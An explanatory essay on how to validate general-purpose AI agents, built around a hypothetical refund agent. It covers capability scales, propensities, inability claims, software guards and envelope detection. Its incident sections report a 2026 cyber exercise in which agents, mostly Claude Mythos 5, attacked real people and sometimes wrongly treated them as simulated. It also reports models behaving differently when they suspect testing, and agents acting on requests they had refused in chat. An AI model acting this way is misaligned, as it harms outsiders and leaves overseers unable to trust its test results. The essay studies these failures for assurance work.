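A coverage score for tools relies on a list of tools, but there is no equivalent list of tasks for a general-purpose model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, propose describing every task by the abilities it demands. If all tasks draw on the same few abilities, testers could measure those abilities in a model and predict how it will do on tasks nobody has listed.

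The ADeLe method rates each question on 18 scales, which run from 0, meaning no demand, to "5+". Eleven cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover branches of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, a puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may score 4 for working out what other people believe and 0 for arithmetic.

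Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for scoring each scale and had GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They compared a sample of its scores with levels that five people had agreed on, and the correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. They ran 15 language models on all the questions. For each model and scale, they fitted a curve of success against demand and defined the model's ability as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

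An ability score has the advantage that it does not depend on the mix of test items, unlike average accuracy, including that of Wiesbrock's classifier of cats and dogs. Llama, whose ability score was 4.3, answered 62% of the questions behind that score correctly. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would have lowered its average below 40% but left its ability score unchanged.

The ADeLe Team also used ability scores to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks demand with those their designers claimed to measure. Nine of the 14 received a validity score of 0%. A benchmark's name therefore does not reliably indicate the region for which its results provide evidence.

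### How well the demands predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model to estimate whether it would answer a given question correctly, using the 18 demand levels and a measure of how easy the question is to guess. They compared it with a fine-tuned language model that read the question itself, and with a predictor based on word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers. The figures below, averaged across the 15 models, are the probability that the predictor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Random guessing would give 0.5.

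| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand levels worsen the least on unfamiliar material, which is the main evidence that the levels capture something general. But a score of 0.75 still means ranking one pair in four in the wrong order. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Predictions of average success were more dependable, with errors of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

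Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to their data, which did not cover enough combinations of demands. Eighteen scales with six levels each have

6¹⁸ ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁴

combinations, and 16,108 questions can occupy fewer than two in ten billion of them. Replacing tasks with demands therefore turns an endless list into a finite one, but the full product is still far too large to test.

*Nature* published the ADeLe work in 2026. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the first version predates much stronger models and agents, and asks other researchers to help build new versions. The original battery is text-only, with few questions above level 5 and little that resembles an agent's work. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the 0.88 in the 2025 paper, which measures how well the predictor ranks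 GPT-4o's answers, not how often the predictor is correct.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes using ADeLe to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. The framework uses four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A regulator could average the model's scores or require it to pass a threshold in most of the four.

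Four abilities with six levels each have only 1,296 combinations. This smaller table is adequate for sorting models into two legal categories, but it omits every kind of knowledge, so a hospital can't use it to check whether a model knows enough medicine. Burden and colleagues describe the predictions as routinely reaching 0.85 or higher, but in Zhou and colleagues' results, five of the 15 models reach 0.85 on familiar tasks, one on new tasks and none on new benchmarks.

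Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could do a level-3 task. Checking level 5 directly would then require testing roughly 100,000 people. They suggest testing people on questions of medium difficulty and extrapolating, which again assumes that success falls in a regular way as demands rise.

### Whether success falls steadily

A model's profile of 18 numbers is meant to describe 10¹⁴ combinations of demand levels, which works only if success falls steadily as demands rise. If a model that succeeds at one combination also succeeds wherever every demand is the same or lower, success at level 4 on all 18 scales would cover 5¹⁸, or about 3.8 trillion, combinations.

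Even if success falls steadily as demands rise, there may be no short description of where a model works. A model might cope with hard reasoning in a short question and with easy reasoning in a long one, but fail when the question is both hard and long. A maximum level for each scale would then describe the model's limits wrongly. Zhou and colleagues' trained predictor can represent such exceptions, but a profile of 18 numbers can't.

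The fitted curves cannot test the assumption, because their mathematical form allows only a steady change. Zhou and colleagues also anchored every curve to zero success at level 20 and gave that point half the total weight. The raw correlations are better evidence. They are negative for most of the 18 demands, which means that models do tend to do worse on harder questions.

Models can tend to do better on easier questions and still fail many easy ones. Zhou and colleagues note that models can solve very hard university mathematics and still stumble over basic arithmetic. In an earlier paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions people consider easy are also easier for models. But even the larger and more heavily trained models made mistakes in every range of easy questions. In *M3-Test*, too, models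 that passed a question under the strongest alterations sometimes failed it under milder ones.

The steepness of the curve matters as much as its position. An ability of 4.3 means a 50% chance of success at level 4.3, which no shop would accept for refunds. On a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped form, a model with ability *a* succeeds 99% of the time at level

*a* − 4.6/*s*,

where *s* is the steepness. With *s* = 2, that is level 2.0. With *s* = 1, it is below zero, so the model isn't 99% reliable at any level. Two models with the same ability can therefore have very different validated envelopes.

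The scales would probably add little for the refund agent. Most refund requests make low demands on all 18 scales, so the method would predict success on almost every request. The scales also don't measure whether the payment tool is working or has just timed out.

### Misbehaviour has no single direction

Inability and misbehaviour are different kinds of failure. More ability would help an agent that can't read French, but an agent that refunds a dishonest customer twice may already be able to check for an earlier refund and be too eager to please. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that such tendencies, which they call propensities, need to be modelled differently from capabilities because a system can have too much or too little of them.

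One of their examples offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average winnings are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A very cautious system takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third. Only a system with a moderate attitude to risk takes the second, which is the best. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an ideal band, from *l* to *u*, and multiply two S-shaped curves. If *θ* is the system's propensity, its chance of success is proportional to

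*σ*(*s*(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*s*(*u* − *θ*)),

where *σ* is the logistic curve and *s* its steepness. The first factor is small if the propensity is too low and the second if it is too high. If *u* is infinite, so that too much is impossible, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

Researchers pushed six families of language models to show more or less of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, caution about risk, sociability, and willingness to answer beyond their knowledge. Propensities measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the measurement, and propensities and abilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

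So misbehaviour can also have a short description, but only if a model's propensity stays roughly the same across conditions. That may be a fair assumption for a preference between colours in multiple-choice questions. It is doubtful for an agent that is honest with most customers but gives in to one who claims to be the manager. The agent's *θ* then depends on the context, so testers again need a value for each cell. Anthropic calls this context-dependent misalignment.

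### Claims that cover every condition at once

If a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm, its developer doesn't have to check for that harm under every combination of conditions. Let *h* be the lowest ability with which any system could cause the harm under any conditions in the operating envelope. A model whose ability is below *h* can't cause the harm under any combination of those conditions, whatever it is inclined to do. The developer can therefore make one comparison instead of 259,200, or infinitely many.

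A claim of inability works only for harms that take great skill. The refund agent needs almost none to pay a customer twice, so the shop can't use this argument. It suits large-scale catastrophes better. Testers should make the conditions as favourable to the model as they can, because failure under those conditions is better evidence of inability than failure behind safeguards. Burden and colleagues point out that a calculator or web search can let a model do things it otherwise couldn't, so testers have to state which tools the claim assumes.

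Anthropic's August report relied partly on this argument when it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) independently assessed the rating for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

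The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Their reasoning implies that the rating will eventually stop being valid, though nobody can say when. Models become more capable with each generation, while *h* stays the same or falls as better tools become available. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this judgement would also hold for future models within a specified scope. Specifying the scope of an inability claim is sensible because readers can then see which changes would invalidate it.

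Developers can also set a warning threshold below the dangerous level to give themselves time to prepare, but this works only if they notice when a model crosses it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a separate danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

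Once a model is able to cause harm, a developer who still wants to claim it is safe has to show that the model will not use that ability, or that safeguards will stop it, under all the conditions that did not matter while the model was incapable. Evidence gathered before the model had the ability helps little. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that abilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale.

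### Replaying an incident one condition at a time

In July 2026, a cybersecurity exercise run by AISI reached beyond its intended conditions. The exercise had open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 incidents to its model Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the runs. The other models account for one of the 10 incidents, in 79 runs.

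Nine in 43 is 21%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 35%. That rate applies to one exercise under permissive conditions. It can't show whether the open internet, the missing filters, the instructions or a mistaken belief about the targets mattered most, because all four were present.

AISI's researchers rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and changed parts of it. In one variation, they told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but this did not lower the rate of attacks (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other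 companies.

Changing one condition at a time is good for finding causes. If the attack rate had dropped when the model learned that the target was real, a likely explanation for the other attacks would have been that the model didn't know this. A covering array changes many conditions from one test to the next, so a failure has many possible causes.

The method gives up coverage in return. For the refund agent, a normal case and every variant that changes one factor make 28 conditions, because the 12 factors have 27 values besides the normal ones. These conditions include all 39 values but only 363 of the 668 pairs of values. If the normal case is in English with no fault, the 305 missing pairs include French with a tool timeout. Similarly, AISI's finding about real targets holds when the rest of the scenario is as the researchers built it. A model under different instructions, or with its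 filters on, might respond differently to the same information.

### Being tested as a condition

The incident also makes it harder to treat a simulation as a stand-in for the real world. A model can act differently when it believes it is being tested, so that belief is another factor. For the refund agent, it would double the number of cells to 518,400. Testers can't set this factor directly, as they can the language, because the model infers from its input whether it is being tested.

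A model's belief about whether it is in a simulation can also be wrong in either direction. In July, Mythos 5 often treated real people as simulated. A deployed model could make the same mistake with a real customer, so misconduct still counts against a model that dismisses it as part of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

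Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but also stated more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Training and test recognition changed together, so attack rates alone can't show which was responsible. Researchers would need to compare old and new models when both recognise the test and when neither does.

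Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, is one way to produce tests that a model can't easily distinguish from ordinary use. This is harder with an agent that acts on the world, because the software it interacts with must also respond convincingly.

### From general results to a particular use

In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) question whether any amount of general performance could validate a particular company's agent. They argue that a company's requirements depend on private information that the model's developer never saw, such as its procedures and customers. The people who build the agent often rent a model that may change outside their control. The people who rely on the agent have their own criteria for success, which a developer's general assurances can't cover.

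They also point out that errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes four steps without an error only 66% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. If it corrected half its mistakes, the figure would be 81%. The shop would have to test its own agent to learn which figure is closer, which supports the wider argument. Both authors work at Monitaur, which sells AI governance software and benefits if companies do more of their own validation.

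General results can save a great deal of work for a company that has to do its own tests. A claim that a model can't do something applies, for as long as it holds, to every use of the model with the tools the claim assumes. ADeLe's predictions for unfamiliar tasks are well above chance, so they can help the shop decide which models are worth trying. Failures of other models can also show where to look for problems, as they did in *M3-Test*. But to support its claim about double payments, the shop still needs to test its own agent with its own payment tool and refund policy.

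Benthall and Clark also conclude that once a company has worked out exactly what its agent must do and how to check it, a large general model may no longer be the best choice, a result they call ironic. In many cases, a smaller and more interpretable model could handle the core decisions, and the company would have far less behaviour to validate.

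## Restricting the system so that fewer combinations remain

A shop that has to test its own agent can also change the agent so that there is less to test. Suppose staff take over shipping labels and outgoing messages, and the engineers remove those two tools. The remaining four tools have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, compared with 64 for the original six, so the refund agent's cells fall from 259,200 to 64,800. With every remaining tool available, the number of possible ten-call paths falls from about 60 million to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

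The shop can claim this saving only if the missing combinations really cannot occur, and that depends on how it rules them out.

### Removing, blocking and forbidding

Suppose the shop is worried that the customer-record tool lets the agent edit a customer's bank details. The shop could remove the editing function, add software that rejects an edit unless the customer confirms it with a code sent to her phone, or instruct the agent never to make an unconfirmed edit.

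| Measure | What the shop can strike from its tests | What it still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the function | Every cell in which the agent has it | Whether another tool has the same effect, and how well the agent works without the function |
| Block the action in software | Unconfirmed edits, in every cell | The software check, and what the agent does when the check stops it |
| Forbid the action by instruction | Nothing | Whether the agent obeys, in every cell |

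Removing an action fails if the system can still perform it another way, such as through a tool that can send any request to the shop's database. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied a medical records agent that had two such generic tools. When they replaced these with eight specific tools, the share of runs that broke a rule fell from 39% to 23%. The agent had fewer ways to break a rule, but it could still misuse the new tools.

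The model in *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) supports a formal argument that taking tools away is safe. It treats an agent as a set of capabilities that combine to reach outcomes, and extra capabilities can only add outcomes. If no forbidden outcome is reachable with all six tools, none is reachable with any of the 64 subsets, so the shop has to examine only one set. But the model doesn't cover how well the agent does its job. For example, the refund agent might stop checking for earlier refunds if it lost the order-lookup tool.

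Instructing a model not to do something doesn't reduce the number of combinations to test, because the model may disobey. When Hong and colleagues put rules only in the agents' instructions, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one rule, depending on the agent and the test. A model's replies in conversation are also a poor guide to what it will do. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares models' replies with their tool calls on 2,304 prompts. When models had a tool, they carried out some of the unsafe requests they had refused in chat, in some cases 66% of those refused. The shop therefore keeps forbidden requests in its test plan, with refusal as the correct result.

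### Rules that software can enforce

To find out how many of an agent's rules could be enforced by software, Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no rules, and another 24% gave it only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five benchmarks had general rules precise enough to verify, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. They used two of these five, one for an airline's customer service and one for a car's voice assistant. For the medical-records agent, they had language models write the rules.

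Software could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. For 88 of those, a simple check was enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Most of the other 33 rules required judgement about tone, invented information or common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and software cannot reliably decide what counts as asking. The airline could unlock compensation only for customers who type the word "compensation", but then customers who ask in other words would get nothing.

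Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the checks, using GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
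| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks guaranteed that no run broke these rules, because the software rejected every call that would have done so. The agents still completed at least as many tasks as before, although the airline's gains were too small to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent can learn from an error message which rule it was about to break, and then try something else.

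The refund agent's payment tool could enforce two rules: refunds for an order never exceed its price, and money goes only to the bank account on the customer's record. These rules would hold in all 259,200 cells and on every path through them, including untested paths. But they depend on the data the tool reads. If the first check used the same stale order record as the agent, both would miss the earlier refund. The check has to read the payment system's ledger, and the ledger has to show each payment before the agent can request another.

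### Testing the parts separately

Engineers can also test each part of this kind of software by itself. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one part guarantees a condition that another part relies on.

Suppose the shop splits its agent in two. One part, the reader, turns each conversation into a form with the order number, the type of request and the amount claimed. The other, the payer, receives only the form and the shop's records, and decides what to do. The reader's result depends on the language, channel, type of request and fault condition, which have 3 × 3 × 10 × 5 = 450 combinations. The payer's decision depends on the customer type, jurisdiction, type of request, fault condition and 16 sets of tools, which have 7,200 combinations. Testing both takes 7,650 runs instead of 64,800. Adding a fourth language would require 150 more runs instead of 21,600.

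The shop can add the two numbers only if the form captures everything in the conversation that should affect the payment. Suppose a customer mentions that a branch has already given her half the price in cash, and the form has no field for this. The reader fills in every field correctly and the payer applies the policy correctly, but the customer still gets too much. Engineers who test a car's detection and braking separately run the same risk.

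Two parts can also do harm together even when no field is missing. For example, one agent might be allowed to edit bank details and another to pay refunds to the account on record. Neither agent can send money to a thief on its own, but a thief who persuades the first to change the account number can then ask the second for a refund. The payment check will approve the refund because the money is going to the account on record.

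Spera proves that separate tests cannot exclude such cases. Write cl(*A*) for everything reachable from a set of capabilities *A*. Then

cl({edit}) = {edit}, cl({pay}) = {pay}, but cl({edit, pay}) = {edit, pay, theft}.

The proof needs only this small example, and Spera acknowledges that security engineers have known about the problem for decades. In 900 recorded sequences of tool calls from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that required several capabilities at once, though this figure doesn't measure how often such steps are dangerous. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the method, shows that a computer can quickly work out what a set of tools can reach. But someone must first list the ways capabilities combine, and a shop that had never thought of this theft would leave out the combination that allows it.

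*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a chain of three layers. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and bring water where residents need it. The first layer checks the plan before the robot looks around, and guarantees that it includes only authorised rooms. The second layer relies on that guarantee and checks the surroundings. It blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor. The third layer relies on that speed limit and controls the robot's movement, stopping it if a resident steps in front of it.

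If *p*₁ is the probability that the first guarantee holds, *p*₂ the probability that the second holds given the first, and *p*₃ the probability that the third holds given both, then

P(safe) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃.

With their illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the formula gives 0.857. It does not assume that the layers fail independently, but it requires testers to measure each layer on cases that the earlier layers have let through. If testers know only how often each layer succeeds overall, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the most they can guarantee is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

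Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can replace all three layers, because the information each one needs becomes available at a different time. This is a good reason to check an agent at several stages, but less reason to insist on exactly three for a refund agent, which has no body to control. The paper also lists unsolved problems. Engineers have to estimate the probabilities again after a model update. If several layers use the same language model, one confusing input can make them all fail. And when an assumption fails, even by a small amount, the guarantee that depends on it no longer holds.

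### Guards and very small domains

Engineers can go further and place almost no trust in the AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the premises that testing alone cannot support very strong claims and that nobody understands a neural network well enough to argue from its design. They recommend surrounding the AI with guards, simpler components that check its actions and intervene when necessary. Ideally, a guard contains no AI, so engineers can analyse it with traditional methods.

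One example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The drone then stays inside whatever the AI decides, so nobody has to test this for each combination of mission and instructions. Designers can also simplify the surroundings, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track, where it does not need to recognise cyclists.

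An ordinary self-driving car is harder to guard, because a guard that prevents collisions has to detect other road users. If it uses AI to do this, it may make the same mistakes as the car, but with simple sensors it may brake abruptly and too often. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the car's operational design domain (ODD) into very small ones, called micro-ODDs, each with its own guard. In dense traffic, the guard could combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras to look further ahead and adjust the speed. Another component detects which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the guard.

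Dividing the domain does not reduce the total number of conditions, but each guard handles only a few of them. The arrangement then relies on the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is simple enough that engineers might manage it without AI.

The shop could define a small domain of its own, limited to unopened items that cost less than 50 euros and whose return the warehouse has already scanned. An ordinary program can check all three conditions in the order system and approve the refund, leaving the language model to talk to the customer.

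Guards work less well if acceptability depends on something they cannot observe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model that rewrites a text. A guard may be unable to tell whether the user is improving her English or disguising plagiarism, because the request and the result can be identical in both cases.

### Recognising requests outside the envelope

A restriction on where an agent may work is useful only if something notices when the agent is elsewhere. With numerical conditions, engineers can derive the boundary from data. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center do this for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each of *N* recorded flight states gets a score *α*ᵢ(*x*), which is close to 1 when a new state *x* is very similar and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined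 score is

*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*_N(*x*)),

and *x* counts as inside the envelope if *α*(*x*) is above a threshold. Because the score falls gradually, the system can warn the crew before it crosses the boundary.

The researchers used 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones, each described by a few numerical variables. More than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the known envelope. However, it also rejected about 35% to 54% of the valid states, depending on the threshold, mainly because the recordings did not cover large parts of the envelope. This caution suits aviation, but the method checks only whether a state resembles the recorded ones, so it treats a dangerous state that appears in the recordings as inside the envelope. The method was also less reliable in an artificial test with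 five variables and sparse data, where the region it drew depended strongly on one setting.

Refund conversations have no such distance because, as Bensalem and colleagues note, nobody has a suitable measure of how far apart two meanings are. Deciding whether a request belongs to the agent's job therefore requires judgement, and developers often leave that decision to the same model that does the job.

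Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well models judge this. They wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose agents, listing what each should and shouldn't do, with examples, and ran the agents on 20 open-weight models. They then asked the agents factual exam questions unrelated to their jobs. On average, the agents failed to refuse 12% of these questions. When another model reworded the questions to resemble the agent's own subject, the agents failed to refuse 71%.

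Stricter models wrongly refused some valid requests. In English, a Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions but also 27% of valid requests. The largest Qwen model accepted 99% of valid requests but refused only 29% of the disguised questions. Reminding models of their instructions helped considerably. Models released since 2025 may do better.

Real requests can also be harder to classify than those in the test. Lei and colleagues kept only the valid questions that three checkers all considered on topic, which left out borderline cases, and a shop will receive many of these. A customer who bought three shirts at a discount may ask how much she would get back if she kept two, which is both a refund question and an arithmetic problem. Another may ask the agent to write his complaint to the courier, and staff could reasonably disagree about whether that is part of the agent's job.

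The shop can still monitor the parts of its envelope that software can detect, such as the language, whether there is an attachment, the amount claimed and whether a tool has failed. If any of these is outside the tested values, the software can pass the conversation to staff. This would catch a customer who writes in Finnish, but not a condition that nobody thought to monitor.

### What restriction costs

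Every boundary blocks some requests the system could have handled well, as happened with the aviation monitor and the Mistral model. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a layer that blocked every action would satisfy their definition of safety. A safety figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of valid tasks the system completes.

The software checks in Hong and colleagues' study didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, because they mostly blocked actions that were wrong anyway. Restrictions that exclude useful work do reduce what the agent can complete. If the shop's small domain covers 600 of its 1,000 daily conversations, staff have to handle the other 400, and the shop loses much of the benefit of having an agent.

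People may also switch to other AI systems. A customer whom the agent turns away might ask a general chatbot about her rights, and an employee whose approved tool refuses a task might paste the case into a personal assistant. Hong and colleagues point out that individuals may accept risks from such assistants that a company would not. The shop's agent would still work only where the shop had tested it, but more of the work would happen outside the conditions it had tested. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

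### Validating deployments instead of models

If restriction makes validation possible, perhaps a general model can be treated as a component, and only its deployments need validation. Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft certification supports this view, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree that assurance is impossible without knowing the application. They add that a specific purpose can remove hazards. For example, a medical advice system doesn't need to query its language model about making chemical weapons, so its designers can make such queries impossible.

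Yet Bloomfield and Rushby also write that general-purpose AI must be assured independently of particular applications. Because it supports many applications, it faces more demands than any single one, so it should perhaps meet a higher standard, although that standard is harder to reach.

Testing each deployment separately may not be enough to catch rare failures. Suppose a model has a flaw that affects one conversation in 100,000 at every shop that uses the model. A shop that runs 299 tests has about a 0.3% chance of seeing the flaw. If 1,000 shops pooled their tests, or the developer ran all 299,000 itself, the chance would be about 95%. Testing the shared model is the more efficient way to find flaws that appear everywhere, but each shop has to look for flaws that depend on its own tools and policy.

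The view also needs a broad definition of deployment. The cybersecurity exercise of July 2026 harmed no customer of a finished product, but its agents acted against real people and organisations, so a test with internet access needs its own envelope. When a developer offers a general assistant directly to the public, the deployment is little more than the general model, so validating only deployments leaves the developer with the same endless list of tasks.
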